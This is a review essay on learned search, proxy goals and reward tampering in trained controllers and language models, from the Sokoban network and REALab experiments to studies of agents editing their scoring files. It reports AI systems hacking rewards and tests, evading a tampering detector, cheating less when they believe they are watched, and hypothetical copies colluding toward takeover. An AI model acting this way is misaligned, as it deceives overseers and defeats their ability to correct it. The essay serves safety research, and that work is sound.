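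Experiments that interfered with the network tested this account. Clearing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active, as the account predicts. Multiplying the strength of the connections that extend paths by 1.4 let a network trained on ten-by-ten boards solve a 40-by-40 level. Four other networks, trained separately, contained the same kinds of channels and connections.

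This is good evidence of search. The network generates competing pieces of a plan, removes those that run into obstacles and chooses among the rest. It makes these choices square by square, which may explain why the 2024 study could not find a value for each complete plan.

It is less clear whether the network explicitly represents an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues liken the path channels to a value function, because targets supply positive values, obstacles supply negative ones, and the connections carry both along a path. But the network has no known component that scores a whole plan, and changing which squares count as targets might require changing many connections. NicholasKees and janus suggest that a general search algorithm should keep its goal separate from the rest of its machinery, so that the goal can be replaced. By that standard, the DRC looks more specialised.

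The evidence for a proxy is weakest. Training penalised every step, yet the values in the path channels do not reflect the length of a path. The network usually takes the shorter route only because a short path connects a box to its target sooner. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. They call the mismatch benign, and in ordinary levels the network still does roughly what its designers rewarded.

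Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the DRC settles the question of whether mesa-optimisers that act in an environment exist. This conclusion is reasonable if the path channels count as an objective. But no study described here demonstrates search, an explicit objective and a harmful proxy in the same network.

The DRC would be a good place to look for all three. Its input shows targets as pink squares, which could all be placed beside the right-hand wall in the training levels and elsewhere in the test levels. The network would be searching for ways to satisfy a proxy if, in the test levels, path segments grew backwards from the wall instead of from the pink squares, and suppressing those segments changed where the agent pushed its boxes. This experiment would combine the CoinRun test with the analysis of path channels.

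The DRC may also be unusually easy to study, because its hidden state has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a second game, Mini PacMan, and in another type of network that played Sokoban. They leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

### Chess players, regression and tool use

Evidence from other networks is less complete. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found signs of look-ahead in the chess-playing network Leela Chess Zero, but they did not investigate a wider ability to plan. A network could represent a likely future move without comparing it with alternatives.

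In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers internally minimise regression error by fitting linear regressions to examples in their prompts. The objective is fairly clear, but it belongs to a prediction problem. Taufeeque and colleagues object that this is not agentic behaviour, since fitting a line to data does not involve choosing actions to reach a goal.

*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) studies transformers that do choose actions. The network has to identify a hidden answer. It can answer at once or first call tools that give clues, but each call reduces the reward for a correct answer.

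A simplified example shows why planning helps. Suppose the question is whether two switches are in the same position, and each tool reads one switch. One reading alone leaves the odds at 50 percent, while two readings settle the question. If each call reduces the reward by 10 percent, the expected rewards are:

| Choice | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.50 |
| Call one tool, then answer | 0.45 |
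| Call both tools, then answer | 0.81 |

A rule that looks only one step ahead answers immediately because the first tool call seems worthless, while a planner calls both tools.

Wu and colleagues compared their trained transformers with four known policies in situations where those policies disagreed. Transformers trained only on the final reward behaved most like an exact planner. Those trained on rewards for each step's immediate progress behaved most like a rule that looks one step ahead. Giving each action more credit for later progress shifted behaviour from the one-step rule towards the planner. The same contrast appeared in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that read descriptions of the tools in plain language.

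The progress reward is a proxy for the final reward, and the networks trained on it behaved accordingly. But unlike the CoinRun controller's proxy, this one came from the designers.

The experiment also does not show that any of these transformers searches. Wu and colleagues stress that their comparison finds the nearest of the policies they considered and cannot identify a unique internal algorithm. A network that had learned "with two switches, call both tools" would match the planner on the example above without searching. Decoding the networks' beliefs about the hidden answer helped little, because probes could read them about equally well whichever reward the networks were trained on. The networks differed in how they turned those beliefs into decisions, which the probes did not capture.

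### How search magnifies errors

Search matters for safety partly because it favours plans that a slightly wrong objective overrates. Suppose a controller compares several plans that are all worth 0, and its estimate of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If it picks the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate is too high by an average of about 1.5 with 10 plans, 3.2 with 1,000 and 4.4 with 100,000. Individual estimates are no less accurate when there are more plans, but a wider search is more likely to find a plan whose value is greatly overestimated.

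Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of overestimation in simulated robots. They started with MR.Q, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment but normally picks actions directly with a policy network. They then added a search that generates many short action sequences and scores each sequence $\tau$ by

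$$V(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t R(z_t, a_t) + \gamma^N Q(z_N, \pi(z_N))$$

Here $z_t$ is the predicted situation after $t$ steps, $R$ is the predicted reward, and $Q$ is the learned estimate of all reward after the last predicted step. The search covered $N = 3$ steps, so most of a plan's score could come from $Q$.

Adding search made performance worse in 16 of 17 environments, mainly because the value estimates became much too high. Search chose the actions in the training data, but the value function trained on estimates for actions that the policy network would have taken. These actions were often missing from the data, so their estimates were unreliable and tended to be too high. Model inaccuracy does not explain the drop in performance, because a similar algorithm, TD-MPC2, had a model that was about as accurate and did better with search in 12 of the 17 environments.

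To address this, Chang and colleagues trained ten value functions and always used the lowest of their estimates, so a plan scores well only if all ten rate it highly. The table shows average scores, which can be compared within each row but not between rows. The scores in the last column also reflect a few smaller changes to the algorithm.

| Benchmark | No search | Search added | Search with the lowest of ten estimates |
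|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Going back from ten value functions to two lowered the Gym score by 0.63, so the pessimistic estimates account for much of the improvement. They made little difference on the Control Suite, where search still did slightly worse than no search.

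Even with perfect estimates, search can also fail because it may never try the good plan. Chang and colleagues describe a chain in which one of ten actions leads forward at each step and the other nine lead to a dead end. A search that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63 percent chance of finding the right sequence for three steps, but only about one chance in ten million for ten steps. This is a failure of competence, which is less worrying than competent pursuit of a bad plan.

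A learned proxy could lead to the same kind of overestimation, since nothing makes it match the true reward in unfamiliar situations. A controller that runs right out of habit goes wrong only where running right is a mistake, but one that searches widely for the plan with the highest proxy score may find the unusual situations where the proxy is high and the true reward is low. If its weights are frozen, the low reward does not correct the proxy for the next attempt.

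The cooling controller's designers guarded against this by penalizing uncertainty, which they could do because they had written the search and knew where its estimates entered. Designers would first have to find the estimates in a search that a network had learned through training. The risk also depends on how widely the network searches, and the DRC compares only a few path segments on a small board. Chang and colleagues studied searches written by programmers, so their results do not show how much a learned search would magnify the errors in its own objective.

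## When would a controller tamper with its own signal?

A controller that searches for the plan with the best sensor reading may find one that improves only the reading. Suppose a heating system can aim its vents, and its reward depends on the room's thermometer. It can earn the full reward by blowing warm air at the thermometer while the rest of the room stays cold. A candle near the thermometer would have the same effect, but here the controller causes it.

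In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish two forms of this behaviour in agents, which may still be learning while they act. In *reward function tampering*, an agent changes the rule that computes its reward, for instance by rewriting a program. In *input tampering*, it leaves the rule alone and falsifies the information the rule receives, as the heating system does. A hypothetical self-driving car would also be doing this if it used a bug in its GPS receiver to make itself appear to have arrived, then stopped driving.

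### Fake diamonds

Both forms can occur in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The designers want the goal area to contain diamonds and no rocks.

In the input-tampering version, the reward function counts the diamonds that the agent's camera shows in the goal area. The camera covers four squares. Whenever the agent steps on a certain tile, a fake diamond appears in the camera's view, like a picture taped to the lens. The agent gets the most observed reward by filling all four squares with fakes and walking to the goal area. If it never moves the real diamond, its true reward is zero.

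In the version with a changeable reward function, two numbers determine the reward:

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

The designers intend $\theta_{\text{diamond}} = 1$ and $\theta_{\text{rock}} = -1$, but the program starts with the two values swapped. The agent can correct them by visiting a user, or flip the sign of either one by standing on a tile. To maximise observed reward, it makes both values positive and collects rocks as well as diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2 per step, while the true reward is 0.

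### Tracing the incentive

Everitt and colleagues analyse these cases with *causal influence diagrams*, graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects and which include the agent's actions and rewards. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. In the diagram, this requires a path of arrows from an action, through the event, to a reward. The camera example contains two such paths:

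$$\text{action} \to \text{real diamonds} \to \text{camera image} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{action} \to \text{fakes on the lens} \to \text{camera image} \to \text{reward}$$

Training that strengthens whatever raises the reward does not distinguish between them.

If no causal path from an agent's actions to its reward runs through an event, the agent has no instrumental goal to cause that event. Even when such a path exists, the agent may have no incentive to tamper. Tampering gains nothing if the reward is already at its maximum, and it can hurt the agent when the agent relies on the same camera as the reward function, because the faked input also obstructs the agent's own view. The incentive is stronger when the agent and the reward function have separate sensors.

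The diagram also assumes that the agent chooses its actions to increase observed reward, which a trained network need not do. A higher reward reading would not have advanced the goal of the maze controller that ran to the top right corner. Even a controller that does not pursue reward can tamper with its signal if blowing on the thermometer earned reward in training.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

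One remedy changes how the agent evaluates its plans. An ordinary agent scores each future state $S_t$ with the reward function that will be in force at that time, $\Theta_t$, so it can gain by changing that function first. Under *current-reward-function optimisation*, an agent planning at time $k$ scores every future state with the function it has now:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

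If a controller scores plans with its current scoring function, a later change to that function adds nothing to a plan's score. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a related 2016 result, that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent judges futures by its current utility function.

However, such an agent may resist correction. If it expects a new reward function to change its later actions, it has a reason to protect the old one, even from its designers. Everitt and colleagues avoid this with an agent that plans as though its current reward function will determine all its later actions. This agent does not resist the user, but it also leaves its reward function unprotected from accidents. The table shows what the best policy for each design does in the grid.

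| What the agent pursues | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Observed reward | Makes both numbers positive, collects rocks and diamonds |
| Today's reward function, anticipating changes | Avoids the user, collects rocks |
| Today's reward function, ignoring changes | Lets the user correct it, collects diamonds |
| The user's real preferences, which it has to learn | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |

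In the last design, the controller treats feedback as evidence about what the user wants. It has no reason to falsify that evidence, but it could have a reason to gather more by unwelcome means, such as interrogating the user.

Current-reward-function optimisation relies on two main assumptions. The first is that the reward function influences the world only through the agent's actions, and the second is that the reward depends on the state of the world, not on the reward function itself. The first assumption fails if people can inspect the reward function, because the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

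The proposed remedy for input tampering is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has put a fake diamond on its lens can still know where the real one is, so the fake earns it no reward. This works only if the agent's observations sometimes reveal the truth and the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs. Suppose a network represents 90 percent confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and further training changes the representation of that same belief to $(0.1, 0.9)$. An unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour.

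None of these designs helps if the reward function they protect rewards the wrong thing.

### Rewards made of blocks

Most simulated environments cannot show tampering because the agent's actions cannot affect the channel that delivers its reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) puts the feedback inside the simulated world. Two blocks on the floor store each reward as the distance between them, and the agent can push or carry them. Moving one block falsifies a single reading, while moving the other falsifies every later reading. The simulator records both the value written to the blocks and the value the agent reads, so researchers can measure the difference.

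*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compares several training methods on this platform. The agent collects small apples worth 1 point each and can unlock a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. An episode counts as tampering if the written and observed values ever differ by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
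|---|---|---|
| Secure reward, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The ordinary agent went to the blocks and ignored the apples. The detector caught every episode in which a separately trained agent tampered, but an agent trained against the detector learned to evade it by moving both blocks a little at a time. This agent tampered without setting off the detector in 46 percent of episodes.

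In the approval methods, a supervisor scores each action, including its later consequences, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected score. The agent therefore has no reason to set up future opportunities to tamper, but it still tampered when collecting apples brought it close to a block.

*Decoupled approval* removes this remaining incentive by asking for a score on a different action from the one the agent takes. Suppose working deserves a score of 1, while pressing a button deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score the agent reads. If the agent reads a score for the action it takes, pressing gets 10 and working gets 1. With decoupling, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, takes one and asks about the other. If it presses the button half the time, the average score is 6 when it asks about working and 5 when it asks about pressing, and this one-point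 difference stays the same however often it presses.

The same reasoning applies to the policy gradient. Let $k$ be the action the agent asks about, $\delta(k)$ its true score and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k)\big]$$

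The last factor is always zero, so tampering does not change the average update. This holds only if $c$ is independent of the question. The method would fail if a button raised only the scores for pressing it.

The experiment also gave the approval methods an unusually good supervisor, a network trained on the true reward. The tampering rates include accidents. The agent with a secure reward disturbed the blocks in 6 percent of episodes, even though it had nothing to gain from moving them.

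### Forecasting what an experience will teach

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea of judging changes by current values into a training method. It starts with experiences that contain no tampering, which it uses to train a model of the reward and an estimate of future reward. Each new experience then goes through a check:

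1. If the observed reward is close to the model's prediction, the agent keeps the experience as training data.
2. Otherwise, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It simulates both copies from the same starting points and scores them with the current reward model and value estimate.
4. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

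In one test environment, an agent should move a box up, but a faulty cell gives it 5 points each time it presses a button that moves the box down. A copy of the agent that learns from this bonus keeps pressing the button. The current reward model was trained without the bonus, so it gives that copy a low score, and the agent discards the experience.

If each score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, keeping an experience can make the forecast policy at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than discarding it would, because one score may be $\varepsilon$ too high and the other $\varepsilon$ too low. This limit applies to one experience at a time, so small losses could still add up.

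Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four gridworlds and on three simulated robots, with ten runs each. One robot arm, for example, could collect a false bonus of 50 by holding its tip in a small region for 15 frames. Agents trained in the ordinary way learned to exploit the false rewards. In all seven environments, agents trained with the new method ultimately performed comparably to an agent trained on the true reward.

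A simpler method, which froze the reward model after its initial training and dropped the forecasts, did almost as well. Its agents still matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven environments, so much of the benefit may come from learning a reward model on clean data. The forecasts clearly helped in a gridworld where taking a shortcut loses the agent points only when a supervisor is present. There, nine of ten runs with the frozen model did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward.

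In the remaining environment, the agent waters tomatoes, and stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered. This is input tampering, and the method prevented it only when the researchers supplied a model of the world that stayed accurate when the agent stepped on the bucket. Belief-based rewards have the same limitation, since the agent needs some way to know the true state of the world when what it sees is false.

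The method also depends on clean starting data. In the box environment, every run succeeded after 300 initial training steps without the faulty cell, but without those steps it did no better than ordinary learning. On the robots, the checks made training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

### Language models that edit their own scores

A language model with access to files can sometimes change its score by editing text. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from flattering a user's political views to marking unfinished work as complete. They then gave it a copy of its own training code, where it could alter its reward, something no earlier task had rewarded it for doing.

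The model altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent, and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never altered its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to flatter users greatly reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it. The researchers made tampering easier by telling the model that it was in training and giving it a private space to plan.

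The count may also overstate how often the model meant to cheat. A reader who examined 25 apparent cases in the published transcripts saw signs of bad intent in 14, and found only 6 in which the model was clearly malign and hid the edit. In other cases, the model seemed confused. For example, it changed the reward to work out the right answer. The researchers replied that training might have taught the model to invent innocent explanations, and the reader found this more plausible after looking at more examples. Even a quarter of the original count would be well above the comparison model's count of zero.

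Later models tampered without such preparation. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told models to win against a chess engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly and hacked the game in 88 percent of runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board.

Designers can block the most direct form of tampering by scoring a model with a program it cannot edit. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave two small language models machine-learning tasks and let them edit any file, including the one that computed their score. The models edited the scoring file in half of the episodes. When the researchers calculated the score with a protected copy, none of these edits affected it, although runs took about 25 to 31 percent longer. The rate of one half is weak evidence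 about the models' dispositions, because it was the same for both models and the study counted any edit to the scoring file as an attempt. Protecting the scoring program also did not stop a scripted attacker from training on the test answers, which succeeded every time.

A model may find ways around measures that protect its signal. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used programming tasks with tests altered so that no correct solution could pass them, and undid any edits to the test files before scoring. Qwen3.6-27B still passed the tests in 30 runs, and a second model confirmed 20 of these as cheating. In one case, Qwen3.6-27B reasoned that it could not change the tests, so it created a missing file that they needed.

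Edits can have longer-lasting effects when a system improves itself. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examined agents that repeatedly rewrite their own *harness*, the software that runs a language model, gives it tools and records its results. A language model acting as auditor reported tampering in every system, from 18 percent of iterations in one to 85 percent in another. In two systems that ran for 80 to 100 iterations, some edits from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agent.

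These rates are rough. In tests with known answers, the auditor found 75 percent of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of similar harmless ones. If an iteration contained ten such harmless edits and the errors were independent, the auditor would have a 48 percent chance of flagging at least one. The study also counts problems such as incomplete records as tampering, and its definition does not consider whether the model intended them.

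Surveys of the newest models usually combine score-tampering with other kinds of cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested tried to cheat and that models did not reliably admit it. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The methods included searching the web for answers and probing the test software.

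The security company Gray Swan found much larger differences between models in December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the company's test covers 25 scenarios and counts both tampering with the scorer and other harmful shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives a rate of 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

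A low rate of cheating in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often Fable 5.2 cheated in an environment designed to tempt it, then added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The comparison covered just one environment and took a few days, but it suggests that Fable 5.2 cheats less when it believes its behaviour is being measured.

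## How do the risks compare?

A controller can do harm because someone falsifies a signal it follows, because its habits competently pursue a proxy, or because it searches for plans that satisfy a proxy. No study measures all three risks on one scale, so the entries in this table are judgments based on separate experiments and arguments. Most of the experiments used small simulated systems.

| | Follows a signal | Has fixed habits aimed at a proxy | Searches for ways to satisfy a proxy |
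|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cause harm? | Anyone who can alter the signal or the controller's beliefs about it | Nobody has to, since an unfamiliar situation is enough | Nobody has to, and the controller may create the harmful situation itself |
| Does ordinary testing reveal it? | Not while every test signal is honest | Only if a test separates the proxy from the goal | Only if a test separates them, and a capable controller may behave differently in tests |
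| Does it end when the honest signal returns? | Usually, sometimes after a long delay | No, because no signal was false | No, and the controller may have made correction harder |
| What does more capability do? | Improves the pursuit of false targets, and perhaps the detection of false signals | Makes the habits more effective, including where they are wrong | Finds more plans that the proxy overrates |

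One controller can belong in several columns. A language model that plans how to please its grader follows a signal and searches too.

### Who needs what access

An outsider who wants to misuse a controller that follows a signal needs access to that signal, which can be easy to get. At the simulated Cologne junction, the attacker only had to send false vehicle reports for one approach to the junction, and knowing the controller's weights helped little. Anyone who can write in a language model's prompt or training text can influence its beliefs about its grader, though one route may work better than the other.

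A controller that has learned to follow the wrong signal can fail without an attacker. *Malign generalization without internal search* describes a lunar lander that trains on landing pads that are always red, although the actual marker of a pad is the pair of flags around it. The lander learns three rules for red ground: which thruster to favour when it is to the left, which to favour when it is to the right, and how to descend when it is directly below. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander steers competently into the crater. Someone with red paint could choose where the lander goes down without touching its sensors or software, but could only make it seek red ground.

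A controller that searches can fail in the same situations and can also cause them. The heating system that blows warm air at its own thermometer is a simple example. The search may find such a strategy even if nobody thought of it in advance.

### What testing reveals

Ordinary tests use accurate signals, so a controller that follows its signal perfectly will pass them all, even though a false signal would mislead it. Designers can find this weakness fairly easily, though, because they know which inputs the controller receives and can falsify each in turn. It is harder to discover that a controller has learned to pursue a proxy for its goal, because someone first has to suspect the proxy. The CoinRun controller seemed to have learned to collect coins until researchers moved the coin.

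A further problem with behavioural tests is that a language model that reasons about its graders may recognise them. Redwood Research proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training inside an isolated container. A model that seeks only its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if it knows that developers will then not deploy it. But the model may not believe the offer, and training against the behaviour could teach it to distrust later offers. The test also works poorly on a model whose main goal is to be deployed, which has a reason to hide its motives.

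Developers may notice a problem and still respond badly. In the 2020 debate about networks that learn while they run, Shah asked whether problems would appear in real systems well before those systems were powerful enough to be dangerous. Another participant thought the disagreement was more about how developers would then respond. Developers might misunderstand the cause, or understand it and still apply a superficial fix.

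### When the harm ends

The two-lever controller recovers from a false reward as soon as it reads one true zero on the wrong lever. Learners that average their rewards can take much longer. In the earlier bandit example, an attacker kept the UCB algorithm on the worse arm for nearly all of a million rounds. If the attack then stops, UCB still avoids the better arm until its bonus for rarely tried arms closes the gap between the two averages. With the numbers in that example, each new pull of the better arm requires $\log t$ to rise by about 1/9, so the number of rounds must grow by a factor of

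$$e^{1/9} \approx 1.12$$

The learner could therefore keep choosing the worse arm for almost 120,000 more rounds without receiving another false reward. Once it tries the better arm, the true rewards raise that arm's average, and the learner should keep choosing it. The effects of false data can last even longer if the data is used in retraining, because it changes the weights.

The lander's camera showed the red crater accurately, so there is no faulty signal to fix, and the lander will keep heading for red craters until someone retrains it. A controller that searches for plans that score well on a proxy will also persist until it is retrained. But its search could also favour plans that prevent correction, if correction would lower the proxy's score. The last part of that entry in the table refers to this risk, which is a prediction from theory. The Sokoban network, which provides the best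 evidence of learned search, does not show this behaviour.

### Can habits be as dangerous as search?

Demski at first considered controllers without search less worrying, and thought a dangerous inner optimiser would be rare and appear without warning. In the 2020 debate, however, Demski saw no reason why training would stop partway along the spectrum from thermostats to general learners, which made harmful goals inside trained networks seem probable.

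*Malign generalization without internal search* makes a stronger case against relying on the distinction. A controller could be a long list of rules of the form "in this situation, do that", and each rule could call a powerful subroutine, such as one that proves theorems or finds the fastest route to Paris. Some subroutines might search, but the error could lie in the outer list, which misclassifies the situation and calls a capable subroutine with the wrong goal. An inspector who looked only for a search with a bad objective would miss the error.

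Hubinger replied that such a system is an optimiser whose objective depends on a switch, and that the switch should be easy to read with interpretability tools. Hubinger worried more about systems whose objective changes in response to their own optimisation, as human goals seem to, and thought that only optimisation was likely to make a system's skills robust enough to cause serious harm, but was "pretty uncertain" about this last point. The other side objected that an objective full of special cases explains no more about a system than the system's source code does.

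Much of this disagreement is about what to call the outer list. On the practical question, the lander example shows that habits can cause competent harm, but not that they can cause as much harm as search. Habits stop working when the situation changes enough, which limits the damage. Redwood Research gives a similar reason for suspecting that rote cheating, such as always hardcoding the answers to faulty tests, is less dangerous than seeking reward. That limit becomes much weaker if rote habits can use strong general-purpose tools.

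Researchers also disagree about which description fits current language models. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one side sees their misbehaviour as "a bundle of miscellaneous habits" that were useful in training. The other side considers this empirically wrong and says the evidence against it is growing across models. The grader-gap results favour the second view for o3, because a fixed habit would not reverse when only the model's belief about its grader changed. They provide little evidence about models in which nobody has found such a reversal.

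### Promises from outsiders

If a model does what it believes will be rewarded, people other than its developers can influence it by offering rewards. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) examines this possibility for *fitness-seekers*, its name for AIs that want reward, deployment or something else closely tied to success in training. Many fitness-seekers would be satisfied with little, so developers could win their cooperation with small rewards. A hostile person or another AI could do the same.

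The post describes one way a few ambitious copies of a model could recruit the rest. Most copies seek only a high reward for their current task and have no reason to help one another. Such a model is therefore useful for monitoring its own copies, since hiding their misbehaviour would not increase its reward. But an ambitious copy could leave a message in shared memory promising reward to any copy that helps it. If a takeover looked feasible, the promise would be believable, because keeping it would take almost none of the winner's resources.

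A more speculative version could arise without anyone sending the model a message. The model might reason that whoever eventually controls the world will reward past actions that helped them, and then act for the party it expects to win. Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, wrote a separate post on this question in February 2026, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* Redwood considers the effect plausible but "quite uncertain".

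A model that cares about rewards beyond its current task has a clear reason to act on promises of distant rewards. Redwood Research notes that even a model without that interest might act on them if it believed it was in a simulation run by an AI that had already taken over. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) offers weak evidence that some models look beyond the current task. Researchers trained a model to cheat, then asked it to write a prompt for a classifier that would detect cheating. The model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier, even though nobody would use the classifier on the current task. Because the researchers had deliberately trained this model to cheat, its behaviour is a poor guide to how often ordinary training would produce similar reasoning.

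There is also evidence that promises in a prompt have very little effect. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared incentives that changed a task's actual payoffs with statements such as "you are graded on accuracy". The effects fell into two separate groups that differed by a factor of 2.3 to 18. The study concludes that verbal incentives have no effect unless they are part of the task's structure. An attacker who only writes "I will reward you" may therefore achieve nothing.

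This result is compatible with the grader gap. Højmark and colleagues used thousands of documents to train beliefs about the grader into the weights, and the late o3 checkpoint's rate of promise-breaking then differed by 78 points depending on the belief. A model may ignore an incentive it reads about in a prompt but act on one it has been trained to believe in. This suggests that, for now, being able to influence training text is more serious than being able to add a line to a prompt. That could change with more capable models. Redwood expects manipulation to become a concern once AIs can reflect on why they act as they do and raise new considerations of their own.

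Redwood suggests several defences. Developers could train copies of a model in situations that look identical, using reward functions designed by different people, and deploy only the copy trained on the developers' own reward function. A model that knows this has a reason to heed only the developers' incentives, because that gets a copy deployed. Developers could also watch the model's reasoning for references to outside incentives, or satisfy its wish for reward in advance so that outsiders have less to offer.

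*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares an unsatisfied model to a hungry dog. Hunger makes the dog work for the trainer's food, but only while obedience looks like the best way to eat. If there is food on the ground, or the trainer cannot see what the dog is doing, a hungry dog is harder to manage than a fed one.

### Correction and intrusion through one channel

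As with the dog's hunger, if an operator can correct a controller by changing a signal it responds to, an intruder can manipulate it the same way. Woodruff tentatively counts the operator's ability to make such corrections as an advantage of reward-seeking. If developers fail to give a reward-seeking model the right values, it may still avoid actions that would endanger its reward, such as attempting a takeover.

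A small calculation shows when following the signal is worthwhile. Suppose the controller needs a correction from its operator in a share $c$ of sessions, and an intruder sends a false one in a share $q$. Ignoring a true correction costs $L_c$, and obeying a false one costs $L_q$. A check rejects false corrections with probability $d$ and wrongly rejects true ones with probability $f$. The average cost per session is

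$$c\,f\,L_c + q\,(1-d)\,L_q$$

With invented values of $c = 5$ percent, $q = 1$ percent, $L_c = 1$ and $L_q = 10$, the costs are:

| How the controller treats corrections | $d$ | $f$ | Cost per 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys all of them | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Ignores all of them | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Uses a good check | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Uses a check that is too suspicious | 1 | 0.38 | 1.9 |

Without a check, this controller does better by ignoring its operator, because false corrections are rare but cause large losses. A good check removes nearly all of the loss. The last row uses the error rates that Nik Khah measured when Qwen2.5-72B judged a source's honesty and nothing in the game had changed. Even that check does better here than both simple policies, although it discards more than a third of the operator's corrections.

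The usual way to check a message's origin is a digital signature. The operator signs each correction with a secret key, and a program outside the network discards anything without a valid signature. This protects commands better than it protects measurements. A signature can prove that a reading came from the right thermometer, but the thermometer will also sign the false reading it produces when someone holds a candle beside it. Signatures also don't help if the operator's own grader rewards the wrong thing, or if the intruder has already changed what the controller learned by altering its training text.

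The strongest objection to the trade-off is that operators can correct a controller without using the signal, by switching it off or retraining it. A reward display could not redirect the CoinRun controller, but moving the coin in a small share of its training levels greatly improved its behaviour. The objection is a good one when the operator can wait for retraining. It does not remove the trade-off entirely, because someone can also falsify the training data, but far fewer people usually have access to a training process than to a sensor.

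Another objection is that ignoring the reward signal may not make a controller much more secure. The maze controller never reads its reward, but an intruder could probably still direct it through the image it receives. A designer could therefore lose the ability to correct a controller and still leave it open to attack. The trade-off holds for one channel at a time, and a controller usually has several, which can also help the designer. If a controller compares two thermometers, an intruder has to falsify both, even if neither reading can be verified on its own.

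Dependence on a signal might not make a controller correctable. Hubinger held that following an external signal matters for deception as well as for correctability. A network with a detailed model of what its designers want may pursue whatever it currently believes they want, so that new information redirects it. But it may instead have a goal of its own and use the model to look obedient until it no longer has to. Both networks change their behaviour when the signal changes. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align as an unresolved question. According to the paper, the case for expecting this is strongest when the model pleases its overseers now to achieve something else later.

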